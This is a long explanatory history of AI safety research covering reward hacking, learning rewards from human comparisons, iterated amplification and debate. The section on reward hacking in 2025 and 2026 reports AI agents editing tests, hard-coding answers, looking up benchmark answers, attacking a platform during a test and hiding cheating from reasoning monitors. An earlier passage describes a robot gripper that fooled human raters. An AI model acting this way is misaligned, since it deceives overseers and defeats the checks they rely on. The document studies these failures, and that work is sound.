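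Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values the three rooms equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, it will rank cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer the opposite. If it earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's ranking of two plans, even though the reward leaves out the kitchen. So some omissions are safe, but it is hard to tell which by looking.

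Skalse and colleagues then proved that if every possible policy is allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is hackable unless it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Correcting the boat's score therefore removes one bad pair of policies but leaves others, unless the new score is perfect. They point out that their definition is strict, because a single bad pair makes a proxy hackable even if training never leads an agent to it. But when an agent can choose from only a finite set of policies, useful and safe proxies always exist.

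### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

Reward hacking is now common in language-model agents, which carry out tasks by writing and running code. Developers train and test these agents largely with automatic checks, such as whether a program passes a set of tests, but an agent can pass the tests without writing a correct program. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) introduces a set of programming problems in which an agent can do this by writing the expected answers into its code or editing the test files.

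*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, much like the trip wires proposed in 2016, and measures how often agents take them instead of doing the work honestly. Across seven agents, 57.1% of the judges' verdicts classed the solution as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Prompting the agents to keep their solutions valid lowered the overall rate by only about six percentage points, and one model's rate rose.

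Laboratories and outside evaluators report similar behaviour. Rogero (2026) gathered their findings in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. The evaluator METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one benchmark. Anthropic reported that the same model sometimes worked out which test it was taking and searched for the answers online, and that it found them in two documented cases. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rogero writes that they were apparently trying to cheat on the test.

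It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more often. Rogero cites one benchmark on which they cheated less and others on which they cheated more, with exceptions for particular model families. RL training may matter more than general ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and a sibling model with extra RL training did so in 13.9%. This result is suggestive but comes from a single model family.

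Nobody has a remedy that keeps working as models improve. Sources generally agree that tests that are harder to exploit reduce cheating, though an agent often looks for another exploit when one is fixed. Anthropic found that a model that learned to reward hack in training became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage safety research. Anthropic had some success with "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable, so that it does not learn to cheat against instructions.

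Clark said in 2025 that the boat is no different from a language model optimizing a confusing reward for being helpful. He is right about the basic mechanism. In both cases, training strengthens whatever behavior scores well, and a high score is easier to get than the result the designers wanted.

But the boat example omits much of what evaluators now worry about. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed reward signals from environments with too few constraints, while acknowledging that the two overlap. The boat-racing agent had a flawed reward signal, but it earned every point within the game's rules. An agent that edits its tests or breaks into another company's computers bypasses the task altogether.

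The boat agent also had no way of knowing that it was supposed to finish the race. *AI Safety Gridworlds* raised this difficulty about its miniature version, where nothing in the reward indicates that stepping back and forth is worse than driving round the track. Modern agents get their instructions in words, and some understand that they are breaking them. Rogero quotes OpenAI models that wrote "Let's hack" in their reasoning during training. In a 2025 METR test, a model cheated in 80% of runs, whether or not the prompt asked it not to. In a benchmark by the researcher Kunvar Thaman, 72% of the reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, but Thaman thought the models often presented their exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

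Finally, anyone watching the screen could see the boat's failure. Evaluators today often have to use other language models to read an agent's reasoning after the fact, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) calls the available methods underdeveloped. Developers can't simply train the cheating out by penalizing whatever these monitors flag, because models trained this way can learn to leave the evidence out of their reasoning and keep cheating, as Rogero reports.

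## Learning rewards from human comparisons, 2017 to 2018

After the boat race, OpenAI's safety team concentrated on human feedback, one of the remedies Clark and Amodei had suggested. Six months later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presented the first result, agents that learned their task only from people comparing short video clips, without being given a reward function. Christiano and Amodei wrote the paper with Tom Brown, also at OpenAI, and three researchers at DeepMind.

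A deep RL agent needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for a person to watch and score. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict a person's judgments, and the agent learned from the predictions. Earlier researchers had learned rewards from comparisons on small problems where engineers had picked out the relevant features by hand. Christiano and colleagues applied the approach to simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and to Atari games that the agent saw only as pixels.

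### How the training loop works

The method has four parts, which run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The software takes pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person side by side.
3. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell", in which case the software discards the pair.
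4. The software refits the reward model to the person's answers, and the agent continues training against the new version.

To choose the clips, the software keeps several copies of the reward model, usually three, each fitted to a different random sample of the answers. It draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs and shows people the pairs on which the copies' predictions differ most. Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

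Fitting the reward model requires a rule that connects rewards to choices. Let *R<sub>A</sub>* be the sum of the predicted rewards over every step of clip A, and *R<sub>B</sub>* the same for clip B. The model's probability that the person prefers A is

*P*(A over B) = exp(*R<sub>A</sub>*) / (exp(*R<sub>A</sub>*) + exp(*R<sub>B</sub>*))

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. It works much like Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training then adjusts the network to make the following loss as small as possible, summed over all the comparisons:

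loss = −[*μ<sub>A</sub>* ln *P*(A over B) + *μ<sub>B</sub>* ln *P*(B over A)]

Here *μ<sub>A</sub>* is 1 and *μ<sub>B</sub>* is 0 if the person chose A, the reverse if they chose B, and both are ½ for a tie.

Suppose the model gives clip A a total predicted reward of 2 and clip B a total of 1. Then *P*(A over B) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. If the person chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If they choose B, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and training lowers the predicted rewards in A and raises those in B. Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between them. The researchers therefore rescaled the model's output before the agent used it.

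People also press the wrong key. If the totals differ by 10 and the person picks the lower clip by accident, the loss is about 10, and a few such mistakes could badly distort the model. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which changes the probability to 0.9*P* + 0.05. This keeps the probability of any answer from falling below 5%, so the loss from the same mistake is only about 3.

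### Results with the true reward hidden

To measure how well this worked, the researchers took standard benchmark tasks, hid the true reward from the agent and used it only to grade the result. To remove other clues, they blacked out the score on the Atari screen and stopped ending episodes when a robot fell over, since an agent could learn from the ending alone that falling was bad. For comparison, they ran a simulated rater, a program that always picks the clip with more true reward.

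On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons came close to agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, they slightly outperformed the agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggested that the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before success, which makes a task easier to learn. In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues added that differences in reward scale or exploration settings might explain the result instead. Human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were clearly better. The raters were told to prefer clips in which Ant stood upright, which turned out to be good guidance.

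Results on the seven Atari games were more uneven. With simulated comparisons, agents matched or approached ordinary RL on BeamRider and Pong, learned more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never caught up on Space Invaders and Breakout. Agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons usually did about as well as those trained on simulated ones or slightly worse, and the Qbert agent never got past the first level. On the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human comparisons beat those trained on the true reward, because the raters favoured any progress towards overtaking a car, while the game rewards only overtaking itself. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) described the failures more bluntly than the paper did in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, writing that the system "failed to work at all" in Qbert and Breakout. Every result with human raters comes from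 a single run, so small differences mean little.

The contractors who did most of the rating were applying criteria they had been given, rather than expressing their own goals. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were instructed to judge first by how far the robot's centre moved to the right, and to break near-ties by its height. These instructions are close to a reward function written in English. The benchmarks therefore show that comparisons can convey a known goal with little human effort, but they are weaker evidence that people can convey a goal that nobody knows how to write down.

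Three further demonstrations, rated by the researchers themselves, come closer to that. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars instead of passing them from about 1,300. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the backflipping agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The staff also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which worked but produced a backflip they thought much less elegant. The researchers judged these behaviours from videos and did not report success rates.

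"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" gives the share of the agent's behaviour that people reviewed as less than 1%, while its conference abstract and DeepMind's announcement give about 0.1%. The lower figure seems too low for the Atari and backflip runs. An Atari run lasted 50 million steps, and 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover 275,000 of them, or 0.55%. For the backflip, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips add up to 45 minutes out of 70 hours, or about 1%. Even so, the method reduced human review enough that human time was no longer the main obstacle. The researchers estimated that the computing for an Atari run cost about $25 and that the labour for 5,000 comparisons, at the US minimum wage, cost about $36.

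Other researchers could also check the work, unlike most of the Universe demonstrations. OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* announced RL-Teacher, an open-source version with a web page for the raters and a reward model that plugs into any agent.

### The descent from semi-supervised RL

The design closely follows the proposal for scalable oversight in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". It combines two of the approaches Amodei and colleagues suggested for semi-supervised RL: a model that predicts the reward and an agent that asks about the events it would learn most from. The experiments cover all three stages of the 2016 plan, which were simple control tasks, Atari games and robot locomotion.

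The main change was to ask people for comparisons instead of rewards. Christiano and colleagues found that people compare clips much more consistently than they score them. On the robotics tasks, a reward model fitted to comparisons also worked much better than one fitted to the true reward totals, probably because the rewards varied so much in size. On Atari, neither kind of data was consistently better.

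The new experiments also made the task harder by blacking out the score, so the reward model had to learn from the gameplay what people wanted. In the easiest Atari experiment proposed in 2016, the agent could have read the score on the screen and learned what it meant from the few times it saw the real reward.

This was the first OpenAI project that clearly pursued the agenda. OpenAI presented it as a step towards safe AI and as representative of its safety team's work, and both members of that team took part. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had proposed testing whether an agent with scarce feedback can learn nearly as well as one that sees its reward all the time, and the researchers ran that test.

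### Two problems at once

Amodei told Wiblin in July 2017 that the paper worked on "the reward hacking, scalable supervision side of things", though he called it only one little bit of progress. His claims about reward hacking and scalable supervision need to be checked separately.

Human oversight can take a lot of time because an agent needs many judgments or because each judgment is hard to make. The researchers estimated that their method reduced the amount of human interaction by a factor of about a thousand, but it did not make individual judgments easier. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described an owner who would need several hours to decide how well an office had been cleaned. The contractors needed only three to five seconds per comparison, because it is easy to see whether a robot has fallen over. The method worked poorly when clips were harder to judge. The researchers suspected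 that short clips of Qbert confused the raters, which would explain why the agent failed on the first level.

OpenAI also reported a failure that does not appear in the paper. In one task, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object while people rated it through a camera. It learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The staff fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth. They knew to add the lines because they could tell that the robot was not holding anything, and they would have no reason to make such a fix on a task where nobody can tell.

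The gripper is also a case of reward hacking, similar to the cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems" that covers a mess so that nobody sees it. The reward model may have predicted the raters' answers quite accurately, and more answers from the same camera angle would only have reinforced the mistake.

The method removes one cause of reward hacking, the need for a hand-written proxy such as a game's score. If an agent starts exploiting the current reward, a person can mark the behaviour down and the reward model will change. This might not have stopped the boat, because knocking over targets could look like good play in a clip of under two seconds. The method also introduces a new cause of reward hacking, because the learned reward is a neural network with errors, and training pushes the agent towards whatever the network overrates. Amodei and colleagues had named this risk in 2016.

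Christiano and colleagues showed the problem by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Leike and colleagues explained that as the agent improves, it reaches situations on which nobody has given feedback, so the reward model has to extrapolate. If its estimate is too high, the agent learns to seek those situations out. The failure is therefore also a case of distributional shift, because the agent's changing behavior gives the reward model inputs unlike its training data.

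One of the ten defences against reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues listed in 2016 was to train a fixed reward function in advance, so that the agent could not influence it. They noted that this would rule out later corrections, and in Pong the lack of corrections was enough to spoil the result. Continuing feedback allows corrections but lets the agent influence its reward again, because its behaviour affects what people see, as it did with the gripper. A designer therefore has to accept some exposure either to errors in the reward model or to errors by the people who train it.

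Christiano later defended his decision to work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. But he rejected the idea that progress in RLHF is automatically progress in alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

### Adding demonstrations in 2018

In November 2018, four researchers at DeepMind published a follow-up with Amodei and Geoffrey Irving of OpenAI, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). The paper addresses two weaknesses of comparisons. An agent that explores at random may never do anything worth comparing, and a person who only picks between clips conveys just a few hundred bits of information an hour. Demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the task, help with both.

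An expert game tester first played three to nine episodes of each of nine Atari games. The agent learned to imitate these recordings, and a rater, simulated in most runs, compared clips of its early attempts. Training then ran for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps. In each round the agent trained against the current reward model, and the rater's new comparisons then went into the next version of the model. The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons, or about nine hours of work at 750 an hour, and other runs used a half, a quarter or a sixth as many. In some runs the software added comparisons by pairing an early clip of the agent with a clip of the expert and marking the expert's as better.

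About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation on seven of the nine games. The agents did better than the expert on Pong and Enduro, which imitation alone could not have achieved. Demonstrations mattered most in games that are hard to explore, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

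Ibarz and colleagues also compared their agents with agents that used the same algorithm and demonstrations but received the true reward. The average scores below are from runs with simulated raters, the full schedule and the automatic comparisons.

| Game | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
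| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

Agents trained on the true reward scored higher on seven games, often by a wide margin, but they received that reward at every step, while the raters saw less than 1% of their agents' experience. The gap on Seaquest shows a limit of learning from comparisons. The player's submarine has to surface for air, and bringing rescued divers up earns a large reward. A rater choosing between two outcomes gives the same answer whether they are worth 100 and 10 points or 11 and 10, so the reward model has trouble learning how much more one is worth. The agents trained from comparisons never learned to surface and kept shooting.

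They also tried a method closer to the literal meaning of "semi-supervised", using the millions of game frames that nobody had rated to improve the reward model. A leading technique for this brought little improvement and made training less stable. They could not tell whether the technique was poorly suited to Atari images or to reward learning in general.

### Measuring how agents exploit the reward model

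The 2017 paper had shown reward hacking in Pong mainly through videos and lower scores. Ibarz and colleagues measured it directly. For each game, they froze the reward model from their most successful run and trained a new agent with it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than the originals in any game, even though they had a finished reward model from the first step, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

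For those three games, the researchers plotted the predicted reward and the true score over the course of training. The predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed, so someone watching only the predicted reward would have concluded that the agent was still improving. A likely reason is that the reward models were accurate over long stretches of play but less so over short ones, which is a problem in games where an agent can exploit badly timed rewards. The curves show only one run per game, so they don't show how often the collapse happens.

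When feedback continued, Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary reward hacking, mostly when the answers contained many errors. They concluded that keeping a person in the training loop is effective in preventing it in Atari games. However, most of the evidence comes from simulated raters, whose answers are based on the true score and can't be swayed by how the agent's behavior looks. The experiments therefore show that continued feedback corrects the reward model's mistakes when the feedback is sound.

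Feedback from human raters worked clearly worse than simulated feedback in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The raters gave a wrong answer in 5 to 10% of comparisons, but errors at that rate seriously hurt performance only in Montezuma's Revenge. The bigger problem was that the raters rewarded what looked like good play. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not penalize death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit when play restarted.

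An agent that drops the ball on purpose is exploiting a flawed reward, and it learned to do so while people were still giving feedback. Ibarz and colleagues treated this as misalignment between the raters' reward and the game's, separate from the reward hacking they found with frozen reward models. The distinction helps with diagnosis because reward hacking comes from a fault in the reward model, while misalignment comes from the raters' answers that the model learned from. It also narrows their conclusion, because people giving feedback can correct an exploit only if they recognize it.

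## Amplification and debate: oversight of tasks people cannot judge alone

The raters in the Atari experiments missed some exploits even though they could see the game. Their task would be harder still if a system did work that nobody could assess just by looking at it. In 2018, OpenAI's safety researchers published two proposals for training systems on such work, amplification and debate. In both, AI systems help a person supervise AI systems.

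### From costly feedback to feedback nobody can give alone

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) described human oversight as limited by time. A person could judge how well a robot had cleaned an office, but could not do so for every training example. Besides semi-supervised RL, the paper suggested hierarchical RL, in which a top-level agent makes a few broad decisions and delegates the details to sub-agents.

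In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described some tasks as "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can't do these tasks or take in enough information to judge an agent that does. Judging the agent by its results would take years. Using a quicker measure as the reward encourages reward hacking. For example, an agent rewarded for user satisfaction may learn to deceive users.

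The term "scalable oversight" now covers both situations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions. Amodei and colleagues defined the problem as making effective use of limited human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues defined it in 2022 as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The reward models of 2017 got more use out of each rating, which helps with the first problem but does little for the second.

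### How amplification works

In amplification, a person breaks a hard question into subquestions, gives these to copies of the current agent, and combines their answers. The agent then learns to produce the combined answer directly. This makes it a better assistant, so the person and copies of the agent can answer harder questions in the next round.

To save the person's time, a second model, *H′*, learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers. Four processes run in parallel:

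1. The person answers a sample of questions with help from *X*, and the software records every subquestion and answer.
2. *H′* trains on these records to predict the person's decisions.
3. *H′* takes the person's place and answers many more questions with help from *X*.
4. *X* trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

One test task shows how the agent gets started. A permutation *σ* sends each of 64 items to a different one of 64 places, and the question is where item *x* ends up after 13 applications of *σ*. *H* can look up a single application and must ask *X* for anything longer. Since 13 = 6 + 6 + 1, *H* asks where *x* is after six applications and gets *y*, asks where *y* is after six more and gets *z*, and looks up where *σ* sends *z*.

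At first *X* answers at random, so this fails. But *H* can handle two or three applications with lookups alone, and *X* learns those answers first. With *X*'s help, *H* can then handle four to seven applications, then eight to 15, and two rounds later up to 63. The trained agent answers directly and may not use the decomposition.

Mistakes could accumulate from level to level, because each answer depends on two from the level below. If *X* were right 99% of the time on the first level and later levels inherited those errors without adding new ones, accuracy on the fifth level would be 0.99<sup>16</sup>, or about 85%. In the experiment, Christiano and colleagues saw only a slight drop from one level to the next.

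### Results on five algorithmic tasks

The researchers compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which the agent sees the correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, though it took about twice the computation per question. Amodei and colleagues had proposed a similar comparison for semi-supervised RL.

Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification needed far fewer calls to *H*:

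| Task | Calls to *H* |
|---|---:|
| Applying a permutation repeatedly | 7,000 |
| Working out a variable from a chain of assignments | 6,000 |
| Adding up a function over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |
| Finding which tree in a forest contains a point | 20,000 |
| Finding the shortest path between two points | 24,000 |

However, *H* was a hand-written program, and the tasks had known answers, which the researchers needed for grading. The experiments therefore show that training can stay stable when an agent learns from a teacher that relies on the agent itself. They provide no evidence that people can break real problems into smaller ones, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) described the idea as in its very early stages.

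As a realistic example, the paper sketches how someone might compare two designs for a public transit system. The person would ask about usefulness, cost and risks. The cost question would split into construction, maintenance and disruption, and the construction question into finding comparable projects and estimating what they cost. Combining the answers requires value judgments, such as which risks are acceptable, and the researchers hoped that *X* would learn to make them as it learned the task.

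### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) arrived at the proposal in *AI safety via debate* while trying to understand amplification better. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, so the agents can train by self-play, as Go and chess programs do.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where a judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate stops when the losing agent doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind. The judge never hears most of the possible arguments, but if both agents choose theirs well, the outcome is evidence about the arguments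 they left out. This depends on the researchers' central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

They supported the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. In the analogy, the judge is a program that can do only fast calculations, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, the program can solve the problems in a class called P. If one agent proposes a solution and the program only has to check it, as with a completed sudoku, the program can handle the problems in NP. If two agents argue over many turns, it can handle those in PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

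Counting prime numbers shows where the extra power comes from. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, but Alice says 169. The judge can't count that far, but can add and can test whether a single number is prime. Alice has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two must add up to 169. The true counts are 95 and 73, so at least one of hers is wrong, and Bob points to it. She splits that half again, and after about ten splits they disagree about a single number, perhaps 777. The judge sees that 777 is divisible by 3, and Alice loses. Doubling the range adds only one split.

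The result assumes perfect play by agents with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offered it only as an analogy. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed part of this assumption. In the original version, the honest agent might have to simulate an exponential number of steps, but in the newer protocols it needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest agent that uses exponentially many.

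In theory, amplification can also solve problems in PSPACE, but it requires a person to think of useful subquestions, while in debate the opposing agent looks for the weak point. For example, a debate about the best of a thousand holiday destinations can end after two moves if the judge can compare any two places.

### A judge that sees only a few pixels

Language models in 2018 could not carry on such an argument, so the researchers used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only four or six pixels of each image, while both debaters saw all of it. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. Neither could fake a pixel, but the liar could pick misleading ones. The debaters needed no training because a search program chose their moves, simulating 10,000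 continuations before each one.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Honest wins, liar may change digit | Honest wins, liar commits to a digit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

OpenAI publicized a rise in the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, but the two figures are not quite comparable. The judge chose among ten digits when it saw random pixels, which gave the 59.4%, and between only two in the debates that gave the 88.9%. When the liar could change digits during the debate, the judge again chose among all ten, and debate added 11.5 percentage points over random pixels with four pixels and 15 with six. That is still a real gain, since the liar picked half the pixels. The honest side was also at a disadvantage in the 88.9% result, because the liar could try all nine wrong digits and won if any of them worked.

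The researchers also built a website where people could argue about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each debater could reveal one pixel. The honest player usually won these informal games.

Debate was meant for only one of the five accident problems. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the debate paper, *AI safety via debate*, says that debate is not intended to address distributional shift and warns that people might be poor judges.

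### Why human judges became the bottleneck

That last worry led to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), which argued that debate amplifies whatever the judge brings to it. A judge who can follow an argument they could not have thought of may reach better answers than they would alone, but one who accepts anything that confirms a prejudice will train the agents to exploit it. Irving and Askell therefore suspected that debate works only above some threshold of judging ability, and they did not know whether people are above it. In the April 2019 slides *Safety at OpenAI*, Irving guessed that people were near the threshold.

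More machine learning would not settle this, and the language models of the time could not take part in a test, so Irving and Askell proposed replacing the AI debaters with people. Two experts, one of them lying, would argue before a layperson about a question with a known answer. Irving and Askell wanted psychologists and other social scientists to test whether some people judge better than others, whether training helps, and whether teams do better than individuals. They thought a full training effort might take tens of thousands of people. When they announced the paper, they said OpenAI was starting the research and hiring full-time social scientists.

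Informal trials at OpenAI had already shown how easily a debate can go wrong. In one, about computational complexity, even the layperson who had sat through the debate picked the liar. That person had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never noticed. In the next trial, the judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest expert. In the cat-and-dog game, a human liar could be too easy to catch. A judge could make each player name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, which would expose a human liar because people are slow at inventing details, but might not expose an AI.

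*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a longer series of debates that OpenAI's Reflection team ran in the second half of 2019. The questions were physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. The early debates did not work reliably, even when very smart judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and reinterpreted their own earlier statements.

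The team responded with stricter rules. Each round focused on one disputed claim from the previous round. A debater could also cross-examine a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which would not know what had happened since. A dishonest debater therefore had to decide every detail in advance or risk contradicting themselves.

### Arguments with flaws that nobody can find

The stricter rules solved several problems but exposed a deeper one, which Barnes and Christiano call "obfuscated arguments" in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater makes a long argument with an error somewhere in it. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't find the error, so has nothing specific to show the judge.

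Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. The honest debater uses a mathematical test to show that it has factors. The liar picks some number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but a debater who could always tell which one could factor RSA-2048. The liar can likewise say that the honest proof has an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to fool anyone, since a judge could learn that testing for factors is much easier than finding them. But they could build similar arguments for every physics question they were studying, and those were harder to tell from honest ones.

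This undermines the original hope that a judge could trust an enormous argument after seeing one small part of it. An argument is trustworthy only if it is small enough for the debaters to find a flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite a few flaws. Barnes and Christiano thought that many important decisions could not be justified by such arguments, and that amplification probably had the same limit.

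In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a new protocol, prover-estimator debate, to reduce the problem. According to an abstract on the UK AI Security Institute's website, a liar can, with little effort, give an honest opponent a much harder problem to solve. The protocol is a theoretical advance, but it leaves open whether experts can put their ordinary reasoning into a form that meets its conditions.

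### Judges who believe falsehoods, and knowledge that won't decompose

Irving and colleagues had themselves raised a more familiar objection, that people may believe whatever they want to hear. They suggested taking a majority vote, giving more weight to better judges, or training people to judge. Barnes and Christiano encountered debaters whose claims were all true but had a misleading overall implication, so they added a step in which the opponent could challenge that implication. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a protocol can verify the right claim and still leave the judge with an interpretation that one side chose strategically.

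Other knowledge may not break into steps that a layperson can check. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts are justified in being 90% confident of far more things than they could prove to an outsider in a reasonable time. Christiano and colleagues had answered an earlier version of this worry by arguing that a decomposition doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of an agent do only 10% better than one, the agent can still learn from them. This argument is strong for transit planning, where splitting up the work clearly helps, but weak for a doctor's trained judgment.

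In his 2019 slides, Irving considered how to debate the average height of seven billion people. Repeatedly halving the population would take about 33 steps. A simpler method is to have one debater, Alice, state a figure, then pick a person at random and penalize her by the square of the difference between her figure and that person's height. Her best move is then to state the true average. A weather forecast based on intuition is harder to debate. A debater could cite a model trained on past cases, but this would take an impractical amount of computing, and the judge would have to trust the model.

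### Tests with language models

By 2022 language models could argue in words, and most of the testing of debate took place outside OpenAI. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes Anthropic's work building on the 2018 debate proposal. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can ask questions.

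The results depend heavily on whether the debaters have information the judge lacks. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer questions about a text, according to the review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Debate did better in experiments where only the debaters could read the text. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes one of these, for which his group hired half of New York University's debate team. Judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. But when Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges in 2024 on tasks without hidden information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Hiding the text is a convenient way to simulate debaters who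 are more capable than the judge, but it lets them settle disputes by quoting the text, and few real arguments can be settled that way.

Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, with neither side given hidden information. People without expertise chose between two statements before and after reading the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not improve accuracy. Weighted voting by groups of judges raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, which supports the suggestion Irving and colleagues made in 2018.

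These gains are real, but they began from a low start because the experiment deliberately included many people with false beliefs about the topic. The final 57.6% is only 7.6 points better than a coin toss and far below the 90% target that OpenAI's team set in 2019. The debaters also had no training in debate, so the experiment can't show what would happen if they learned to exploit the judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines part of that danger by giving one side deliberate rhetorical strategies, and concludes that cognitive biases do compromise debate as a safety method.

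AI judges would make oversight much cheaper, but their results were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Larger panels of AI judges did not significantly help.

Researchers have also begun to use debate for its original purpose, which was to provide rewards in training. Carro and colleagues cite two results from 2026. Wells and colleagues improved accuracy in mathematics with a weaker model as judge, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found less reward hacking with debate than with ordinary AI feedback, which was the first evidence of its kind.

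These results may not extend far to systems much stronger than their judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, who used chess-style ratings to measure oversight in four games. Debate succeeded more often than the other methods at the same gap in ability, but every method did worse as the supervised system grew stronger.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading laboratory using such protocols in production. It also found no research on how people could oversee the volume of code and experiments that AI systems now produce. Overseeing that volume is closer to the 2016 problem of too little time.

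## Training language models on human preferences in 2019

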